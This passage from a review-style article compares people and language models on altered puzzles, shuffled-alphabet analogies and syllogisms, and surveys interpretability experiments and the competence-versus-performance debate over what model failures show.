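General damage is another possible explanation, because switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more than switching off random heads. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect everything computed afterwards. Studdiford and Lupyan did not restrict the random heads to the same layers, which would have been a stronger control.

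The results also depend on the task. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) describes some attention heads that convert words or symbols into abstract variables and others that find patterns in those variables. A model may use one process to predict what happens to stew and another to continue an abstract sequence. The experiment gives only indirect evidence about people.

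### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The third comparison grew out of a claim that GPT-3 could reason by analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave people and GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, and GPT-3 did as well as people or better on most of them. One kind used strings of letters: if a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

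Such problems appear on various websites, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar examples. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced "counterfactual tasks" to test for this. These tasks keep the general procedure for solving a problem but change a condition that people normally take for granted. A model that uses the general procedure should do about as well on them as on the original tasks. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, changed the order of the alphabet. Their alphabet begins with x y l k w b f z t n and, after ten more letters, ends with p d i c s e.

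*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) gives an example that uses this alphabet. If b f z t becomes b f z n, what should p d i c become? Here n comes straight after t, so the last letter moves forward by one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would write p d i d. The problem has features of both a same-answer and a changed-answer variant, because the method still works but the familiar letter order gives the wrong result.

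Hodel and West made their problems harder by also using steps of two letters instead of one. They tested six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence or replacing a letter that was out of place. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of them, while the accuracy of 121 students stayed high throughout. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, perhaps because it only had to delete or rearrange letters that were already there.

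*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested people and three GPT models on problems with steps of one letter. It changed the alphabet more gradually, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. People's accuracy stayed roughly level, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols.

In the larger study, Lewis and Mitchell added problems in which the second string differed from the first in up to three further ways, such as having every letter doubled or running backwards. The table gives average accuracy across the alphabets tested, including the ordinary one.

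| Further differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

People had a large advantage only on the simplest problems. On problems with one further difference, their accuracy also dropped considerably when symbols replaced the letters. GPT-3 was not given the symbol versions of these problems, which makes it look somewhat better than it should. So people can cope with an unfamiliar alphabet, but only if the rest of the problem is not too hard.

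The journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), limits the claim in its title to GPT models, but *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B also did worse the further the alphabet departed from its usual order.

### Whether GPT-4 failed to reason or to count

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) reply in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the difficulty lay in counting. They argue that solving these problems requires working out the positions of letters in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are known to count badly. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

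They also tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It usually wrote code to look up the letters' positions without being told to. In the problem above, this turns b f z t into 6, 7, 8, 9 and b f z n into 6, 7, 8, 10, so the last number goes up by one. Since p d i c is 21, 22, 23, 24, the answer is 21, 22, 23, 25, or p d i s.

GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the problems, which included steps of one and two letters. The version that could use code solved 22.5% when told not to use code and 70 of 120 (58%) when it did, according to the errors listed in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint. The result with code was statistically indistinguishable from that of 196 people. GPT-4 also did better when it reasoned step by step without code, but still significantly worse than people.

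Hodel and West had posted their problems online before the training data cutoff for this version of GPT-4. To check that the model had not simply learned those problems, Webb and colleagues tested it with a new shuffled alphabet and got nearly the same results.

Code helped more with some kinds of problem than others. GPT-4 solved 35 of 40 problems that involved moving one letter forwards or backwards, but none of the 20 that involved replacing an out-of-place letter. In 16 of those 20, its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example. It failed nine of ten problems about extending a sequence by a two-letter step, because it assumed a step of one and did not run code to check. This failure fits the counting explanation well.

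Lewis and Mitchell reject the explanation. A person can see that s comes next without knowing that c is the 24th letter of the shuffled alphabet. They had also asked GPT-4 for the next letter in shuffled alphabets, and it was right almost every time. They think turning the letters into numbers defeats the purpose of these problems, whose inventors deliberately avoided arithmetic.

Both findings can be true. To name the letter after t, a model only has to find t in the list and copy the next letter. In the analogy problem, it is given t changing to n and has to work out that the two are neighbours. GPT-4 was good at the first task and apparently poor at the second. That weakness can plausibly be called difficulty with counting when letters move by two places, as in Hodel and West's problems. This description is less convincing when they move by one, because recognising that two letters are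 neighbours is arguably part of recognising the analogy.

Lewis and Mitchell also found a result that counting letters can't explain, using grids of digits with one entry missing. A simple grid has the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5, and 6 6 followed by a blank. In the original problems, the blank was always in the bottom right corner.

| Version of the grid | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank in the bottom right corner | 72% | 81% |
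| Blank in a random position | 77% | 48% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |

GPT-4 did better than people on the original grids and much worse when the blank moved, although it correctly located the blank in all nine tests. Moving the blank may have lowered its performance so much because, when the blank comes last, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what language models learn to predict. Unfamiliar symbols made little difference to people or GPT-4.

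GPT-4 was also sensitive to the order of answers when it had to choose which of two stories was more like a third. It chose correctly in all 18 cases when the correct story came first and in 13 of 18 when that story came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order.

The exchange shows that the GPT models' success in 2022 and 2023 depended on details that made little difference to people on simple problems. These models are now old, and neither side tested models trained to reason at length, so the results provide little evidence about current models.

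### Why the comparisons disagree

People's errors seem to have depended partly on whether they had a familiar answer to fall back on and partly on whether they had any sign that the problem was unusual.

| Problems | People had a familiar answer or expectation | The change was pointed out | People's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered riddles | Mostly no | No | Good |
| Everyday scenes | Yes | No | Often poor when the usual effect was absent |
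| Shuffled alphabet | Yes | Yes | Good on the simplest problems |

People coped with a shuffled alphabet, even though most know the alphabet better than they know riddles. A possible explanation is that the instructions warned them about the shuffling and the shuffled alphabet appeared on the screen with each problem, while nothing similar drew attention to the soup being on the table. People also catch the wrong name in the Moses question more often when something draws their attention to it. This explanation comes from comparing separate studies, so testing it would require giving the same people the same altered problems with and without a warning.

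The GPT models were also given the new alphabet and told to use it, but they still did badly. This is the clearest difference from people in the three comparisons. Some of the models' answers used the ordinary alphabet, as expected from a recall error, but others repeated the original string, reversed it or added too many letters, so failing to use the new alphabet was only one of their problems.

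Removing the trick made the riddles easier for people who did not know them. Moving the soup to the table made that question harder, because turning on the stove would no longer heat the soup. The rise in human accuracy in one study and the fall in the other therefore do not show that people reason more flexibly about the riddles than about the soup question.

Model strength had opposite effects in the two more recent studies. Stronger models did better on everyday scenes, which have no famous wording to memorise. On the altered riddles, Claude Opus 4.6 did 23 points worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, probably in part because it had memorised more of the originals. Gemma 4 12B closely resembles people and GPT-5.2 avoids many human mistakes, but neither is representative of models in general.

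Small differences in the test can also change the result. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small models could solve most simple next-letter problems in the ordinary alphabet after seeing two examples, but previous-letter problems remained harder. One of the models, from the Gemma family, got the letter that had to change right only 23.6% of the time but always copied the final, unchanged letter correctly. Lewis and Mitchell, however, found that GPT models did better with a shorter prompt and no example than with instructions and a solved example much like those their human participants had.

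The tools available to a model can affect the kind of mistakes it makes as well as how many. In Lewis and Mitchell's first study, about 39% of people's wrong answers followed a different but valid rule, such as replacing the last letter with "e" instead of with the next letter, compared with 22% of GPT-4's wrong answers. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 run code, that share rose to 38%. The two studies used different problems, so code may not account for the whole change.

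## What causes content effects inside networks

Scoring more answers won't reveal why people and models make the same mistakes. In models, researchers can look for the cause by controlling what a small network learns from, or by changing its internal activity and seeing which abilities get worse. Studdiford and Lupyan did the latter by switching off attention heads.

### Likely answers and common tasks

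An early explanation started from the fact that language models learn to predict the next word. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that models should therefore do better when a task is common in their training text, and when the question and the correct answer are likely text. They expected this even for tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

One test used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png" with a shift of 13. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

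Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

If a solver decodes perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer but one, so it doesn't matter how likely the answers were beforehand. If the solver is unsure of some letters, several answers remain possible, and the most likely wording has an advantage. Belief bias may work similarly, with a believable conclusion in place of a likely sentence.

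Training models to reason at length has weakened the effect but not removed it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, such as forming acronyms from the first or the second letter of each word. A difference between common and rare versions reappeared when the tasks were harder, and o1 generally wrote more reasoning for unlikely answers.

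More recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No shift was more likely than another, but each model clearly preferred some shifts. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, though the counterintuitive ones may simply be harder.

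All these results fit the idea that training text shapes the errors. But none of these researchers changed the training, so the cause could be something else that correlates with likely wording.

### Stored orderings and step-by-step inference

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, controlled the training and used questions about order. Most people can tell at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster. But if they learn that Leo is taller than Max, Max taller than Owen, and Owen taller than Zoe, they have to link the statements to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe.

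Russin and colleagues call the first strategy geometric because the solver compares positions in a stored ordering. They call the second algebraic because the solver applies a rule to the premises one step at a time. The two strategies should respond in opposite ways to distance, the number of premises that separate two items.

Stored positions are imprecise, so neighbours are easy to confuse. If the imprecision follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of correctly comparing two items d places apart is Φ(d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With σ = 3, the value Russin and colleagues use as an illustration, a solver would compare neighbours correctly 63% of the time and items six places apart 98% of the time. Step-by-step inference instead has more trouble with distant items, because they need a longer chain that takes more time, and a solver who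 runs out of steps has to guess.

In the first experiment, 40 people learned which of seven pictures some imaginary aliens preferred. They answered 100 questions about neighbouring pictures, usually with clues on the screen, and found out after each one whether they were right. They then took two tests:

- With the learned pictures and no useful clues, accuracy rose with distance. Average response times for the various pairs ranged from 1.7 to 3.3 seconds and did not depend much on distance.
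- With new pictures and all the clues, accuracy fell with distance. Response times rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair.

Thirty-nine of the 40 people slowed down with distance on the new pictures. The accuracy results varied more between people, and only 22 showed both the rise and the fall.

Small networks that Russin and colleagues trained from scratch behaved similarly. This is only partly informative, because the researchers had taught the networks a procedure for working through the premises that needed more steps for distant items. The 22 open language models they tested had no such training. For real orderings, such as countries by population, the models were more accurate at distance six than at distance one in 82 of 110 combinations of model and subject. For invented orderings of people by height, 15 of the 22 models were less accurate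 at distance six.

### Premises that contradict stored knowledge

If a solver has both strategies, a content effect should appear when the two give different answers. Russin and colleagues tested this by giving 99 people eight statements about the weights of nine animals and asking which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The statements matched reality for 49 people and followed a shuffled order for the other 50.

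The first group was more accurate and much faster, with a median response time of 1.9 seconds against 10.3. But people in that group could answer correctly without reading the statements, and many reported relying on what they knew about animals. A fairer comparison is within the shuffled group, where the correct answer matched reality on half the questions. At distances of two or more, people in this group were right 83% to 87% of the time when the answer matched reality and 56% to 61% when it didn't. As with belief bias, that gap doesn't by itself show that they became worse at following the statements.

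The language models received comparisons that followed the true order, the reverse order or a shuffled order, with an instruction to use only those comparisons. The ordered quantities were the populations of countries, US states and cities, the areas of countries and the body mass of animals. When models answered immediately, they did better with the true order than with the reverse in 81 of the 110 combinations. Letting them reason for longer improved accuracy on the reversed order in 98 combinations, and in 89 the gain was at least ten percentage points at the longest limit, 1,024 tokens (short chunks of text).

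More distant comparisons also tended to need more reasoning before accuracy recovered. This supports the idea that the models worked through a chain of premises, since if writing more text simply helped in general, the benefit would not obviously depend on distance. The same account would explain why a time limit sometimes increases belief bias in people.

### Switching off one strategy at a time

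If the strategies are separate inside a network, it should be possible to damage one without the other. Russin and colleagues looked for the rank direction, a pattern of activity that changes steadily with an item's place in a familiar ordering, and erased it. In other tests they switched off context-reading heads, the attention heads that drew most on the relevant premises while the network reasoned. They did this in their small networks and in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, with similar results:

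| Change to the network | Direct answers about familiar items | Answers after reasoning from the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the rank direction | Less accurate | Little change |
| Switching off context-reading heads | Little change | Less accurate |

In Qwen3-32B, switching off only 32 of the 4,096 attention heads was enough to change the content effect. Erasing a random direction or switching off random heads barely changed it, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

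With reversed premises and no time to reason, the small networks usually gave the familiar answer, so they were right less often than if they had guessed. The accuracy of the language model Qwen3-32B, however, rarely fell far below chance. Its stored knowledge seems to have interfered with the answer without fully replacing it. In a recall error on a famous riddle, the memorized answer does replace the correct one, so an explanation of content effects may not cover every failure on altered puzzles.

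### How varied training changes the strategy

Memorising an ordering makes sense only if a solver will use it often. In an example with values from Russin and colleagues' model, learning one ordering takes the equivalent of 160 single steps of inference. Learning an ordering and answering 500 questions about it from stored positions then takes 160 + 500 = 660 steps, compared with 1,750 for step-by-step inference at an average of 3.5 steps per question. With five questions about each of 100 different orderings, memorising takes 16,000 + 500 = 16,500 steps, while step-by-step inference still takes 1,750.

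Russin and colleagues tested whether networks follow this logic by training small ones on 100 orderings of the same items and varying how often each ordering appeared. The frequency of the m-th most common ordering was proportional to 1/m^α. With α = 0, all 100 were equally common, and with α = 10, one ordering made up 99.9% of the training data.

Networks with varied training did well on new orderings and badly on stored ones, while those trained mostly on one ordering did the reverse. When α was between 2 and 4, meaning the most common ordering made up about 61% to 92% of the training, the same network could do well on both. So a network can learn to reason from premises even if most of its training rewards memorization.

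Conflict between the orderings hurt the networks' memory more than the number of orderings did. When networks learned up to ten orderings, their memory declined more if the orderings all rearranged the same items than if each used its own items.

These results extend an earlier finding about when written reasoning is useful. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) found that models didn't need intermediate steps to predict one variable from another if the two had often appeared together in training. When the training data lacked the right local connections, step-by-step reasoning had no reliable steps to use, and the models' estimates moved towards each outcome's overall frequency.

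Both sets of experiments used small networks and artificial data. They show that the variety of training can determine which strategy a network learns, but they don't show how much of a commercial model's content effect comes from its training text.

### Overlapping signals for validity and plausibility

Syllogisms have no ranks to erase, so they require a different analysis. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) examined ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activity just before it classified an argument as valid or invalid, then subtracted the average for arguments classified as invalid from the average for those classified as valid. The difference is a validity direction in the space of possible activity. They found a plausibility direction in the same way, using the model's classifications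 of single statements as true or false.

The two directions overlapped considerably. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two models examined most closely. The similarity between validity and two control concepts, such as whether a request was harmless, was much closer to zero.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then added or subtracted the plausibility direction while a model judged arguments. Doing this in some of the later layers reversed many of the model's judgements about validity. Adding or subtracting the validity direction likewise reversed judgements about truth. Across models and prompts, an increase of 0.1 in the overlap between the two directions was associated with a content effect about 5.6 percentage points larger.

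This is a concrete version of the idea that believable arguments simply seem stronger. Adding the same amount of "plausible" activity to every argument would change a model's response bias but not its discriminability. However, the directions worked best in late layers, where the model may have nearly settled on its answer, so they might partly represent approval of an answer rather than the process that led to it.

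Step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect from 34.8 to 9.6 percentage points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 1.4 in Qwen3-14B, but it did not significantly change the overlap between the two directions across the ten models. So overlap alone can't be enough to produce a large bias. Perhaps the written steps provide such clear evidence about validity that plausibility no longer decides the answer.

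Moving activity away from the plausibility task and towards the validity task reduced the bias in answers given without reasoning. In Qwen2.5-32B, the bias fell to 7.2 points and accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises, but they did not test this.

### A circuit for completing syllogisms

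Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how a small older model, GPT-2 Medium, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C, and the main competitor is B. They found four stages:

1. Some early attention heads favour B, because the text "all A are" was followed by B the first time.
2. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises.
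3. Another head uses this information to suppress B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the answer.

The researchers call these components a circuit. They disabled the circuit to test whether the model needed it, and performance fell. When they instead disabled the other heads to test whether the circuit was enough, performance recovered.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. The model still needed the circuit, but the circuit alone restored normal performance only when the premises were true, as in "all men are humans", and not when they were false, as in "all people are blond". Changing the subject of the argument, which doesn't affect whether the answer is B or C, made almost no difference on average with letters but a clear difference with words. They conclude that other heads, which carry world knowledge, interfere with the circuit.

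The circuit performs only a limited kind of logic. A model that suppresses whichever term appears twice would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which is a fallacy. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so their results can't show whether the circuit distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones. The model reached 60% accuracy on only four of the 15 valid forms. The researchers found similar patterns in several other models, but none had more than about 1.5 billion parameters. They also note that correcting an initial error in this way differs from how a human expert would apply rules of inference.

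### Making activity less dependent on content

If content interferes with reasoning, a model should reason better when it is made to process an argument as if the argument had no content. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) paired ordinary syllogisms with versions that used symbols in place of the nouns. They trained small add-on networks, called Abstractors, to predict the model's internal activity on the symbolic version from its activity on the ordinary one. At test time, they ran the model once to get the prediction, then again with the predicted activity mixed in.

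They scored the models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the content effect, so a model with 80% accuracy and a 25-point content effect would score 60. These are the results in English:

| Model | No help | Step-by-step reasoning | Abstractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 96.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 63.9 | 76.2 | 97.6 |
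| Qwen 3 14B | 72.3 | 83.1 | 97.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.4 | 86.8 | 97.0 |

The Abstractors also helped in languages they had not been trained on. The average score rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

But the Abstractors probably did more than remove content. With their help, models did better on ordinary English syllogisms than they had on the symbolic versions, by 4% to 17% in relative terms. Maraia and colleagues trained the Abstractors to separate valid from invalid arguments, using only 24 logical forms. The Abstractors may therefore have learned which forms were valid and passed that information to the model. Testing them on forms left out of training would help settle this.

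Step-by-step reasoning helped every model, but Mistral 7B only slightly. Maraia and colleagues suggest that the written steps can contain the same bias they are supposed to correct. This happened in one of Russin and colleagues' examples, where Qwen2.5-32B was given a reversed ordering of US states by population. The model joined two correct chains with the claim that Texas has more people than Kansas. This is true in reality, but it was not among the premises and contradicted the ordering they implied, which led the model to the wrong answer.

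How much bias remains when a model reasons in writing depends on the test as well as the model. Bertolazzi and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B with step-by-step reasoning would score about 95 by Maraia and colleagues' formula, compared with 83 in Maraia and colleagues' own test, although both teams built their syllogisms from the same earlier collection.

Content can affect people's deliberate reasoning too, since students in the 1983 study showed belief bias even when they worked forward from the premises. Russin and colleagues suggest that reasoning is a learned skill, which becomes less reliable on problems unlike those a solver has practised. If so, practice on problems where logic and belief conflict should help, and they cite a 2013 study in which practice and feedback improved people's performance.

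### What the network experiments imply about people

Because researchers can't erase a stored ordering from someone's brain and leave the rest intact, the closest evidence Russin and colleagues cite comes from brain injuries and drugs. In a 1999 study, patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex could not put names in order when the premises were scrambled, much like a network without its context-reading heads. In a 2006 study, people took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, before learning an ordering. They later did better on pairs they had not seen, perhaps because they relied less on deliberate reasoning while learning.

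Russin and colleagues imitated the drug by switching off context-reading heads while their small networks learned, and the networks also did better on untrained pairs. But the drug study had only 11 people in each group, and switching off random heads produced some of the same benefit. An attention head and a region of the brain are also very different, so similar effects of damage are weak evidence that the two work alike.

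The argument about the resources that memorising and reasoning require applies to people more directly. It is at what cognitive scientists call the computational level, which concerns the problem a system has to solve and why a given solution makes sense. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places the argument of *Embers of Autoregression* at the same level. Any learner that needs resources for both memorising and reasoning has a reason to store what it uses often and work out the rest. People and networks could share that reason and still carry out the two strategies differently.

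The effects of distance are somewhat stronger evidence that people and models use a similar procedure, because people took longer and models needed more text as the chain of premises grew. These effects are less informative about stored knowledge. Pigeons, rats and monkeys also do better on pairs that are further apart in a learned ordering, and researchers still disagree about whether the animals represent the ordering or rely on simpler associations.

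## What a failure on an altered problem shows

Russin and colleagues found that a network can have both a stored ordering and a method for reasoning from premises. So when a model gives the old answer to an altered puzzle, that answer alone doesn't show whether the model was unable to solve the puzzle or could solve it but used the stored answer instead.

### The argument from failure

Grzankowski and colleagues set out the argument in three steps, with M for a model and C for an ability such as arithmetic:

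1. If M has C, then M should do well on every type of task for which C is enough.
2. M fails on a task of this type.
3. So confidence that M has C should fall, because C is no longer the best explanation of M's successes.

The conclusion is only that confidence should fall, which is weaker than saying that the model can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can be evidence in this way, but they dispute how strong a conclusion a failure can support.

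One objection is that people make predictable mistakes too. Many people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Psychologists attribute this to a shortcut people take on such questions, and don't conclude that people can't compare probabilities. People who study the words "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream" and "wake" also often remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to some of the plausible falsehoods that models produce.

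Grzankowski and colleagues' closest parallel to an altered puzzle is an old riddle about a father and son in a car crash. The father dies, and the surgeon about to operate on the son says, "that boy is my son!" The stock answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead of the father, or so that it stressed that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues think the Moses illusion happens for broadly the same reason, which is that the solver connects the question to a learned answer too quickly. Early or small models often fell for the Moses question too.

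They present the parallel as suggestive and acknowledge that people may be less prone to the surgeon error. That error also involves overlooking more, since a model that names the dead mother as the surgeon has contradicted a sentence in the riddle, while someone who answers "two" has only accepted a wrong name.

Critics want test problems that differ from the training data by more than a few names, but they rarely say how different the problems must be. Grzankowski and colleagues think they should. Any standard would also have to allow for how heavily people's scores depend on what they have seen before and how a problem is worded.

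It is also unclear how finely to define the ability. On a very detailed theory of belief, a system has beliefs only if it feels uncomfortable when evidence contradicts them, while on a very loose theory, a chess computer has beliefs. Puzzles raise the same choice. If a model invents a trick to explain how 10 peaches minus 3 leaves 7, that is poor evidence that it can judge what a question requires, but it may subtract perfectly well.

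Words like "genuine" make this harder to settle because, as Buckner (2021) warns in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, critics can tighten the meaning of "real" or "genuine" reasoning each time a machine meets the previous standard. He mentions critics for whom "real" learning requires being able to demonstrate from formal definitions what one has learned, which would mean that children don't really learn to walk.

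The remaining objection is that something other than a missing ability may explain the failure. Philosophers and psychologists have developed this one furthest.

### Competence and performance

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because they panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test models are alert to success without competence but tend to forget that a competent system can fail.

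A test may require a skill unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, the words "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". A researcher can measure the probability that a model gives each word, or can ask the model which word is likelier to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared these methods on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The measured probabilities generally did as well as the models' answers or better. A model can therefore follow a rule of grammar and still do badly when asked about it, and Hu and Levy conclude that bad answers alone can't establish that the model lacks the rule.

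A model may also fail because it had too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can take more or fewer internal steps before it answers. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more. Only the number of steps changed, so the early mistake didn't come from a missing ability.

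Interference is probably the closest match to a recall error. In one line of research, small networks learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division. They formed a general method but still made mistakes on new sums because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it. The mistakes stopped when further training removed the memorised answers. A memorised answer to a famous riddle might interfere with a working method in the same way, but showing this would require finding both the answer and the method inside a model that fails on the altered riddle.

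Comparisons with people can also be unfair simply because people often get more help. In one experiment, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a method because people don't use it. A model that has memorised a table of sums can't add, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table, but a model with a general method can, even if that method is nothing like the one taught in schools.

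A failure may still reflect a lack of competence. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a method of checking from research on infants and animals, removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but their clumsiness hides what they know, since they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of speech, and signing removed that obstacle for a chimpanzee called Nim, but he still never mastered the grammar of sign language, which makes a lack of competence more likely.

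Firestone suggests three ways to compare people and machines fairly: give the machine people's limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. The second approach explained why image-recognition programs labelled meaningless patterns as, for instance, a crossword puzzle. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to do the same, they tended to agree with the programs.

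Other gaps remain after such checks. Nine image networks could learn to judge whether one shape was inside another, but were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Firestone found no superficial explanation and took this as a real difference between people and networks of that type, which pass information in only one direction. The difference may be less fundamental than some researchers thought, since Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback connections.

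The human side of a comparison needs checking as well. Buckner calls judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation". Researchers have compared children tested on a parent's lap with chimpanzees tested by strangers behind a plastic screen, without considering how the comfort may have affected the children's results. The same criticism applies to Mirzadeh and colleagues, who did not test their assumption about how pupils would handle sums with the names changed.

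### Replies from the sceptics

Sceptics can reply that people can notice and correct their mistakes. Stressing the wrong name in the Moses question prevented most stock answers, whereas the GPT models did badly with a shuffled alphabet even though the prompt included it. In an experiment that Fascendini and colleagues cite, children aged three to seven also gradually learned to distinguish questions that needed an inventive answer from questions that only looked puzzling.

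But people can correct themselves only to a limited extent. Extra time alone seldom helped them spot a wrong name, and they needed a cue that pointed to the changed word. The stricter prompt that models received for altered puzzles contained only a general warning, so a fair test of this reply would point models to the changed word too.

Sceptics can also say that human failures are narrower. People who overlook the error when a question says Moses took the animals on the ark seldom overlook it when the name is Nixon, while models gave the usual answer to the surgeon riddle even when the altered wording plainly ruled it out. No experiment has found adults' accuracy varying the way GPT-4's did when only the numbers in the Alice problem changed. This argument is weaker for everyday scenes, where people failed on many kinds of question and the strongest models outperformed them.

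The most serious reply is that if competence means what a system could do under ideal conditions, a defender can explain away any failure by saying that conditions were not ideal. To avoid this, the defender has to state beforehand which change will make the failure stop. Webb and colleagues did something close to this when they attributed GPT-4's trouble with the shuffled alphabet to difficulty with counting. Letting the model run code should then have helped, and it did, but not with every kind of problem, so counting was at best part of the explanation.

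Adding a tool also changes what is being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding program that builds its prompts and calls its tools. GPT-4 with code is such a system, so its success is good evidence of what the combination can do but weaker evidence about the language model alone.

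*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes specifying a condition for competence and testing whether a model meets it across a family of problems. A model that fails on an elementary family does not meet the condition, and a higher score may only mean that it succeeds on more of the family. This prevents people from excusing a failure after seeing the result. However, a condition that allowed no lapses would be too strict for people, because adults who sometimes call 798 odd would not count as competent with even numbers.

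### How far a failure should change a belief

The two sides mostly disagree about how often a solver with the ability would fail anyway. An example with made-up numbers shows how much this rate affects what we can conclude from a failure.

Suppose a researcher thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it. On an altered problem, models with the ability fail 30% of the time and models without it fail 90% of the time. Among 100 models of each kind, 30 with the ability and 90 without it would fail. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is therefore 30 ÷ (30 + 90) = 25%.

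Now suppose the problem is ambiguous, so that 70% of the models with the ability also give an answer marked wrong. The chance that a model that fails has the ability is then 70 ÷ (70 + 90) = 44%, only slightly lower than before the test.

| Made-up failure rates | Chance of ability after one failure | After five independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% with the ability, 90% without | 25% | 0.4% |
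| 70% with the ability, 90% without | 44% | 22% |
| 100% for both | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row describes a collection in which the puzzle writers kept only the edits that the model got wrong. The model was certain to fail on those puzzles whether or not it had the ability, so the failures provide no evidence about it. The number of edits the writers had to try would be informative. Malek and colleagues' collection involved a milder form of this selection.

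The last column assumes that the failures are independent. Five failures on renamed copies of one ambiguous problem are closer to a single failure, because the same ambiguity affects every copy.

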